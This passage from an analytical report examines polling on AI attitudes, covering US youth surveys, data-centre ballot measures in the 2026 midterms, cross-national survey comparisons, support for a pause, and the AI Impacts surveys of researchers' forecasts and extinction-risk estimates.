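| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |

The divide between people who use AI and people who worry about it is much clearer here than in the Rutgers survey. But young people who use AI every day have also become less positive about it. The share who feel excited about it fell from 62% to 44% in a year, and the share who feel hopeful fell by 11 points. An influx of reluctant new users is probably not the main reason for these declines, because the share of young people who use AI every day barely changed.

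Gallup concludes that negative feelings are rising even among frequent users. In its figures for daily users, though, enthusiasm fell while anger and anxiety were statistically similar to the year before. Most of the growth in anger must have come from young people who use AI less often or not at all.

Some of the disappointment is with the tools themselves. The share of young people who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell 10 points to 56%, and 80% thought tools designed for speed would probably make learning harder. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37%.

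Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested to Axios that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers. He noted that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest and contrasted them with people in mid-career, who play with AI but don't feel as threatened. Annenberg's spring poll doesn't fit that contrast, since 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30. But the question wouldn't capture a graduate's fear of never being hired, so Hrynowski may still be right about young people.

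### Does using AI mean wanting it?

Economists often treat people's choices as better evidence of what they want than what they tell pollsters, because people have to give something up to make a choice but not to answer a question. They call this revealed preference. By this reasoning, people who say AI development is too fast but keep using AI products must want AI more than they admit.

The blog SmarterArticles similarly argues that if most Americans seriously believed AI was likely to destroy humanity, we would see huge petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. Instead, about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. This compares an American poll with a British march that took place before the warnings of September. Still, the turnout was tiny for a cause with so much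 apparent support.

People who want AI to develop more slowly may still use it, because one person giving it up wouldn't slow it down. Suppose a chatbot is worth $20 a month to a woman who would gladly pay $50 a month for AI to develop more slowly. If she stops using the chatbot, she loses the $20 benefit and AI develops at the same pace, because she is one customer among millions. But she would support a law that slowed every company down, even if it took her chatbot away, because slower development is worth more to her. Her use of the chatbot therefore doesn't show whether she wants AI to advance at its current pace.

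The argument that one person's cancellation makes almost no difference is a better defense against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of indifference. It explains why worried people keep their subscriptions. But one person's signature on a petition also makes almost no difference, and people still campaign in large numbers about other issues. The absence of a mass movement about AI is some evidence that most people's worry about it is not intense.

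### Products their users would rather not have

Experiments about social media show that many people can use a product they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied college students' views of TikTok and Instagram. They ran experiments in which the students' choices had real consequences for them, rather than only asking for opinions.

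The usual way to value a product is to find out how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, the platforms made the students better off. But a popular product can also harm people who don't use it, and Bursztyn and colleagues give social exclusion as an example. Part of what a student gains from Instagram is avoiding that harm. The researchers found that the platforms made students worse off overall once such effects were counted, and that large shares of active users preferred each platform not to exist. They call this a product market trap.

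The experiment shows that people aren't always glad of the things they use, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. A social network depends on other people being there, whereas a chatbot can summarise a report just as well if nobody else uses chatbots. The closest parallel is competition, because students and workers may fall behind if their rivals use AI and they don't.

The larger worries about AI don't depend on such a trap. If AI eliminates someone's occupation, that person suffers whether or not they used it. This is more like pollution, where a driver benefits from driving even if nobody else drives, but still breathes everyone's exhaust. Most Americans also tell pollsters that they want more advanced AI to arrive more slowly, which is a weaker wish than wanting a product not to exist. Researchers could test whether chatbots are such a trap by asking people how much they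 would need to be paid to give them up for a month if nobody else did, and how much if everybody had to.

### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. AI's salience is low when voters can name only one or two issues, as in The Argument's poll, where 6% named AI. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the November midterm elections, Buchanan reported that AI came last, at 1%, in Cygnal's polling on what had driven people's votes.

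The exit polls seem to show the opposite. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, took this as proof that the issue had mattered after all.

The two sets of results are compatible because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues important. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). By that standard, 56% for data centres is unremarkable. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

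People can want action on AI even when other issues matter more to them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Reason argues that concern about data centres is partly about electricity prices, so some voters who chose the cost of living may have had data centres in mind.

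### What voters did in November 2026

One person's decision not to use AI changes nothing, but the result of a local ballot measure binds everybody, and voting takes very little effort. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

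Many people who oppose data centres use AI themselves. In Annenberg's summer poll, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a new data centre in their area, as did 60% of light users and 64% of non-users.

However, these votes were about buildings, and places where nobody objected to a data centre had little reason to hold a vote. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI. The evidence for this is mixed. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that let respondents explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). But CBS News (2026)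 found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. People who give a practical reason such as water use may still be readier to object because they dislike AI.

It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won. Talking Points Memo reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. This correlation may have arisen because Democratic campaigns against data centres turned people who already supported Democrats against the centres. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against the centres, so the candidates differed little on the issue.

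Money from the AI industry did not obviously help the candidates it supported. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million at its launch in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that such groups struggled to turn spending into victories. But Trump's approval rating was 38% in CBS News' early exit polls, and his party was losing for many reasons besides AI. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing similar districts where the candidates disagreed about AI with ones where they did not.

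## Public opinion outside the United States

In polls about AI in general, Americans are among the most worried people in the world, but their support for a pause is typical of Western countries. People in several Asian countries are much less worried, although how enthusiastic they seem varies by survey. Most cross-national questions are about AI in daily life, so the answers are little evidence of whether people want machines that could replace them.

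### Concern and excitement by country

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people in 24 other countries answered the question Pew asks Americans about concern and excitement over AI. Between January and April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a random panel in Australia. These methods reach many people who would never join an online panel. The table shows eight of the countries, with "no answer" calculated by subtraction.

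| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was higher in several rich English-speaking countries, including Australia (49%), Canada (45%), the United States and the United Kingdom, but also in Italy, Brazil and Greece.

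All four Asian countries were below the median for concern, but few people in them were more excited than concerned. The excited share was 22% in South Korea, the same as in Sweden, and only 14% in Indonesia. Most South Koreans chose the middle answer. In India, about a quarter gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. Among Indians who answered, 26% were more concerned than excited, which is still about half the American figure.

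Pew did not poll in China, so the evidence there comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a mostly online annual survey by the polling company Ipsos. Its 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds Chinese data that Ipsos supplied separately. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country said AI products made them nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% across all countries.

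Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, reports that people in Asia and Latin America are still more likely than others to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain say AI products make them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% are excited.

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and many people report both. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, which is one reason its Asian respondents look less enthusiastic. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's survey, mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned people in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. The different questions may explain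 part of this gap, since someone could feel mildly positive about AI without being more excited than concerned. The surveys also cover different countries and are more than a year apart.

Opinion also changes within countries. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. In India, the share who are nervous about AI rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise of any country surveyed.

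### Who answers online surveys

The largest study of trust in AI, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries. Surveying online is a serious problem in poorer countries, where it tends to miss people who live in villages, have little schooling or rarely use the internet. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI at work was also high in those three countries, but only 40% to 48% in most Western countries.

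The Indian figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's face-to-face interviews, in which only 46% of adults had heard of AI. Employees are a minority of Indian adults and probably know more about AI than farmers or the self-employed do. Even so, a survey in which four-fifths of employees regularly use AI covers a rather select part of India. Nigeria's respondents were also disproportionately urban and educated. Stanford HAI notes the opposite pattern in data on whole populations, where AI use rises strongly with income per person.

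The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, so the differences are unlikely to arise only because the Nigerian sample has more young graduates. But these controls can't account for the views of people the survey never reached, and Nigerian graduates who answer online surveys may be more enthusiastic about technology than other Nigerian graduates.

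Pew's results suggest how large the error could be. In Greece, 52% of people who go online less often were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. The national figure was 47%, so a sample made up only of constant users would have understated concern by more than half. The usual error must be smaller, because Greece had a particularly large divide and no real panel is that lopsided.

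The contrast with Asia remains when the sampling is better. Pew reached South Koreans and Japanese people by phone and Indians in their homes, and found little concern in all three countries. The optimism that Ipsos finds in Latin America is more doubtful. Pew interviewed people face to face in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, and found concern above the international median in all three, though only slightly above it in Mexico.

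### Income, trust in government and experience

In Pew's figures, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income ones. The shares varied far more within each group, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States, and from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil. These figures only slightly support the common explanation that people in poorer, fast-growing countries see new technology as a way to get ahead, while people in rich countries have more to lose. Japan is evidence against the link to growth, because its economy has grown slowly for decades and its people are less worried than most.

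Concern about AI is more closely related to trust in government. Poushter and colleagues asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Indians had the most trust (89%) and Greeks the least (22%), with Americans at 44%. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between trust and the share of people mainly concerned about AI, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.5, where −1 would mean concern fell exactly in step as trust rose. Without India it is about −0.4. People in more trusting countries tend to worry less about AI, but trust statistically accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. Australians and Canadians, for example, are trusting but worried, while the Japanese have little trust and little worry.

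This correlation doesn't show that trust makes people less worried about AI, because someone who likes AI for other reasons may also think that regulating it will be easy. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI, so the answers partly measure what people think of their government.

Trust is also hard to measure consistently. In 2025, Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and that spring Pew asked whether they trusted their country to regulate it effectively. In Argentina, 61% expressed trust in Ipsos's survey and 33% in Pew's, while in Germany the figures were 49% and 70%. The different wording may explain part of this, but wording alone would probably have shifted the results in both countries in the same direction. The United States ranked last of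 30 countries in Ipsos's survey, at 31%, but above five countries in Pew's.

The last explanation, that people become less worried as they get to know AI, fits differences within countries better than differences between them. Within countries, people who know more about AI are often more positive about it. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across countries, concern is if anything higher where more people have heard a lot about AI, though the correlation is about 0.4, weak enough that it could be chance with 25 countries.

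In a survey paid for by Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. At least among people who answer such surveys, AI use is now common in both wary and enthusiastic countries, so a lack of experience can't explain much of why their attitudes differ.

None of these explanations accounts for South Korea, a rich country where trust in the government's handling of AI is at Pew's median and concern is the lowest of all. National politics, news coverage and the way people use a three-point scale may matter as much as anything the surveys measured. Some populations are known to prefer middle answers, and 61% of South Koreans chose the middle one.

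### Support for a pause in Europe and Canada

For the Politico poll of September 2026, Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada, and gave them the same choice between pausing and continuing AI development as it gave Americans.

Irtafax reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, describes this as majorities in the US, Canada and Europe wanting a pause. It also uses the phrase "about half", which is more accurate because only Britain reached 51%.

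Americans are in the middle of this group, with 48% supporting a pause. In Pew's survey, the share mainly concerned about AI was 21 points higher in the United States than in Germany, but support for a pause differs by only 3 points between the two countries, which could be chance. How people feel about AI in daily life apparently doesn't predict well whether they want companies to stop building more powerful systems. Germans who are fairly relaxed about today's AI may still see no need for much better AI, particularly because the pause option said that AI was already good enough.

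Fear of extinction is also widespread in all six countries, with between 55% and 65% saying there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Americans were more likely to choose the strongest answer, "almost certain". Irtafax gives a six-country average of 12% for this answer, and 17% of Americans chose it, so the average in the other five countries must have been about 11%.

In Britain and Canada, 53% of respondents would accept their country falling behind in AI if that made development safer, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). Americans rejected a similar trade-off in 2024, but they were asked about China taking the lead. Britons and Canadians also have less to give up, since the leading companies are mostly American. Magyar Nemzet quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, who argues that people fear AI before they have much experience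 with it, because a third of respondents had never or only very rarely used AI software. Even if all of them wanted a pause, they would make up only about two-thirds of its supporters, so the rest must be people who use AI more often.

People in countries without leading AI companies depend on other governments to control those companies, but their trust in the United States and China to do so is low. In Pew's survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, but it has far less direct control over companies based elsewhere.

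Continental Europeans are less likely than Americans or Britons to say that AI is already harming society. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said so, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Much of continental Europe is undecided rather than favourable, and a bad year for AI could turn many of those people against it.

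### Jobs and replacement

None of the cross-national surveys described here includes a question about whether anyone should build AI that can replace people. Pew asks about "increased use" in daily life and Ipsos about "products and services using AI", which most people would take to mean chatbots or the software on their phones. The Politico poll includes questions about more powerful systems, but not about superintelligence, and it covers no country in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Excitement about AI products among Chinese or Indian respondents is therefore not evidence that they support building systems that would replace people.

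The survey questions closest to this topic are about jobs. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 11% of respondents thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely, both unchanged from the year before. People may find it easier to be excited about AI when they don't expect it to replace them soon.

Stanford HAI also reports that more than 60% of respondents in India, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. However, the chart the report cites for these figures shows answers to a different question, so they may be unreliable.

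In that other question, from the survey for Google, respondents chose between using AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, and using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Worldwide, 58% preferred advances and 41% protection. Americans narrowly favoured advances (53%), while 54% of respondents in India preferred protection. This reverses the usual picture of India, but people can be hopeful about AI and still want a government to protect their livelihoods from it.

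Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, tested this more directly in 11 countries in spring 2024. They described different possible effects of workplace AI and asked respondents how strictly it should be regulated. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-leaning people wanted stricter rules than right-leaning people, but the effect on jobs changed answers across the political spectrum. Since a human-replacing system would by definition leave few new jobs for people to move into, these results suggest that it would face more resistance than the AI products in most surveys. However, the survey asked about workplace software and did not ask respondents to imagine a machine that could do everything.

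In all 11 countries, a majority also wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. Support was above 80% in the United Kingdom and around 60% even in South Korea, where there is little worry about AI.

AI may also be gaining importance as a public issue. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. At about the same time, a much smaller share of American voters, 6%, named AI as one of their two most important issues, but people can worry about AI's effects over the next five years and still vote based on current prices.

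## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about machines that could do everyone's work, a subject few pollsters raise with the public. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that such machines would be possible by 2042 under one definition and by 2098 under another. About half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, but they split almost evenly between wanting faster progress, slower progress and the current pace.

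Only about a tenth of the people invited took part. Serious worry is common among the researchers who answered, but the surveys can't show exactly how common it is in the whole field. The dates the researchers predicted are less reliable than the findings about worry.

### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts uses publication, rather than its own judgment, to decide who counts as an expert. It emails everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year and whose address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

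Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that for the latest wave AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. On its web page for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 wave.

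Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how researchers were recruited, mostly using figures from 2023. They received an advance notice, an invitation, many reminders and an offer of about $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part.

### How individual answers become one date

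The main questions about dates concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while most people still had jobs.

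AI Impacts randomly assigns which version of a question each researcher sees. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets the survey cover more subjects without getting longer. Critics have mistaken the smaller number of answers to these questions for a sign that people skipped them. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a standard question answered it.

AI Impacts also randomly assigns each researcher one of two formats for giving dates, which they keep throughout the survey. Those given *fixed years* estimate a probability, such as the chance that HLMI will exist 20 years from now. Those given *fixed probabilities* estimate a year, such as when that chance will reach 50%. The two formats produce different forecasts, even though they are meant to measure the same belief. Sarma and colleagues note that alternative framings produce substantially different results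 in expert surveys, so AI Impacts uses both formats and combines the results.

To combine them, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each researcher's answers. The curve gives that person's probability that HLMI will exist by any given year. They then average the probabilities, year by year:

combined probability by year *t* = (sum of everyone's probabilities by year *t*) ÷ (number of respondents)

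The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Here is an invented example with three researchers:

| | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 90% | 97% |
| Researcher B | 30% | 45% |
| Researcher C | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 42% | 51% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2049, although only researcher A thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. So a combined date of 2042 doesn't mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by then. A combined date also isn't the middle researcher's date, which in this example would be after 2050.

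The forecasts also assume science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a war or an international ban to stop AI development should leave that out. The dates are therefore forecasts of what is technically possible if nobody stops the work, and they can't be used to predict whether a pause will happen.

### Four waves of forecasts

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour |
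|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away. In a survey six years later, the forecast date had hardly changed, but Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the expected wait was about eight years shorter, mostly because six years had passed.

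The big change in the HLMI date came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier (12 by the rounded dates in the table), Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two waves. But AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, so some of the change could come from asking different kinds of researchers. The further five-year move in 2024 doesn't have that problem, because the six venues stayed the same.

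Including a wider range of specialists might not have changed the results of the early waves much. In a 2017 survey, another researcher asked AI and robotics experts a nearly identical question. The median date was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the robotics experts. The comparable date from the machine learning authors in AI Impacts' first wave was 2057.

Forecasters have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. Sarma and colleagues call this moving-horizon bias and note that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. AI Impacts' respondents did not follow this pattern between 2016 and 2024, when their expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is within the 15-to-25-year range. If the next few surveys also put HLMI about 18 years ahead, the bias will look like a better explanation for the forecasts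 than new evidence about AI.

### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answer a question about the full automation of labour instead of the one about HLMI. It covers every occupation rather than every task, and respondents should again consider whether automation is feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

In the 2024 wave, researchers predicted that full automation of occupations would come 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

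The definitions do not easily justify the size of the gap. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI requires AI to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, which leaves no tasks to automate later. A long wait for the remaining professions would make sense if HLMI meant the ability to do most human professions about as well as a typical person, as Sarma and colleagues describe it in one passage.

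Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and framing contribute.

One possible explanation is that the two versions of the question bring different work to mind. Researchers who get the occupation version start by estimating when machines could do particular jobs, including that of an AI researcher, and thinking of jobs likely to be among the last automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations. "Every task" is more abstract, and a computer scientist may picture a list of benchmarks rather than a nurse calming a frightened patient.

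The word "occupation" may also make people think about adoption despite the instruction. Someone who imagines a world without teachers may think of parents, unions and laws, which delay the replacement of teachers without making it technically harder. Different people answer the two versions, so no respondent has to give both answers and notice that they conflict.

AI Impacts' method of combining forecasts widens the gap further. In 2023, the combined probability of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about 2 points a year. For full automation, it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. When the curve is this flat, a small change in people's probabilities moves the date a lot. The two forecasts were 10 years apart at the 10% level and 69 years apart at the 50% level.

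That doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the researchers gave very different probabilities for nearly the same event. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If we draw a straight line between the two published points for full automation, its probability by that year was about 15%.

News reports usually give the earlier date. In her 2022 post, Grace called the HLMI forecast biased because it leaves out the answers on full automation. For anyone asking when AI could replace people, the occupation question is at least as relevant, and there is no good reason to prefer either 2042 or 2098. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, since both forecasts moved to earlier dates in 2023 and again in 2024.

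### Extinction or something as bad

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two places. One question has respondents divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each person also gets one of three more direct questions:

- The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
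- The control version asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause this.
- The 100-year version is the general one with a time limit of 100 years.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only the question about extremely bad outcomes, and the median answer was 5%. In 2022 and 2023 the median was 5% for every question except one, where it was 10%. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across the three direct versions, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%. Of these, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

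The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the most worried researchers say 30% or 90%. The mean is higher because a minority give very large numbers, and although most give small ones, nobody can go below zero to offset them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The median among the 1,321 researchers who answered was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

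The published shares for 2024 allow a rough estimate of how much each group of respondents contributed to the mean of 18.2%. Suppose the 49% who answered below 10% gave 3% on average, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% gave 13% on average. Together they would contribute about 5 points. The remaining 26% would have to contribute the other 13 points, which requires an average answer of about 52%. On these assumptions, about a quarter of respondents would account for about three-quarters of the mean.

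Neither the median nor the mean alone represents the views of AI researchers. The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean is more useful to someone who trusts all respondents equally and wants a single probability, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether the most worried quarter are right.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a few people change their minds. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the median was 5%. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% on the direct questions, and the median for the general version was 10%.

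The mean for the general question rose by only 2.1 points between 2023 and 2024. Kauk gives a standard deviation of 23 points for the 2023 answers. If the 2024 answers were equally spread out, and about half of the 1,489 people got the general version (as in 2023), the margin of error for the change is also about 2.1 points. So researchers probably became a little more worried, but the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce.

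It is also unclear how much of the risk is extinction, because a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs would count too. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents meant, since some wrote in other kinds of disaster. Gizmodo left this qualification out of its headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, and other reports have done the same.

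More researchers worry about familiar harms than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said the same about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control and about growing inequality. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%.

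Many of the researchers who worry about extremely bad outcomes from HLMI are optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

### Pace and safety research

AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 wave, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

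This is far from the six or seven in ten Americans who called AI's pace too fast in 2026, but the questions and dates differ. A researcher might be most optimistic about AI progressing at its current speed and still think companies are careless. Nobody knows what these researchers would have said after the events of 2026.

If 51% of respondents see at least a 10% risk of extinction and only 34% prefer slower AI progress, then at least 17% see such a risk but don't prefer slower progress. Some may think that faster progress would save enough lives to justify the risk. Others may doubt that slowing down would make AI safer, or expect the danger only much later than five years from now. AI Impacts' published figures don't separate these reasons.

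Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about pace, with 72% wanting more of it. Only 34% wanted to slow down, so the 72% includes many who like the current pace or would go faster. But more safety research is easy to support, because it is likely to bring researchers more funding and doesn't require any company to delay a product.

### Nine in ten did not answer

A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) made the standard objection to the 2023 wave, which is that many AI researchers aren't concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who did. The response rate was 15% in that wave and has since fallen to 10%.

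In the worst case, nonresponse makes the results almost useless. Suppose 10% of the people invited respond, and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Those who do make up 5.1% of everyone invited. Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the other 90% agree with them, to 95.1%, if all of them do.

The share of all invited researchers who saw at least a 10% risk depends on how much nonrespondents differed from respondents. If 41% of nonrespondents saw that much risk, 10 points fewer than among respondents, the share among everyone invited would be 42%. For that share to be 25%, only about 22% of nonrespondents could hold that view, less than half the share among respondents. That is a large difference, but it is possible if researchers who think the subject is silly tend to ignore the invitation.

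AI Impacts replies that low response rates are normal for long invitation lists. It cites an analysis that expected a response rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed researchers from the same kind of author list, ended up with 6.2% of those it invited. This is a fair defense of AI Impacts' recruiting, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

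In 2016, the survey team compared its respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't answered, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

Some groups were less likely to respond. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the sample by just 3 or 4 percentage points. Even if their answers differed from men's by 10 points, the total would move by less than half a point. People who had done their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks, so their underrepresentation makes the survey look slightly less alarming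 than it should.

These comparisons cover facts that anyone can look up about a researcher. They can't show whether a researcher who answered thinks the same way about AI as one of the same age, sex and nationality who didn't.

AI Impacts has a better test of whether worried people skewed the result by being more likely to respond. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they felt strongly about it.

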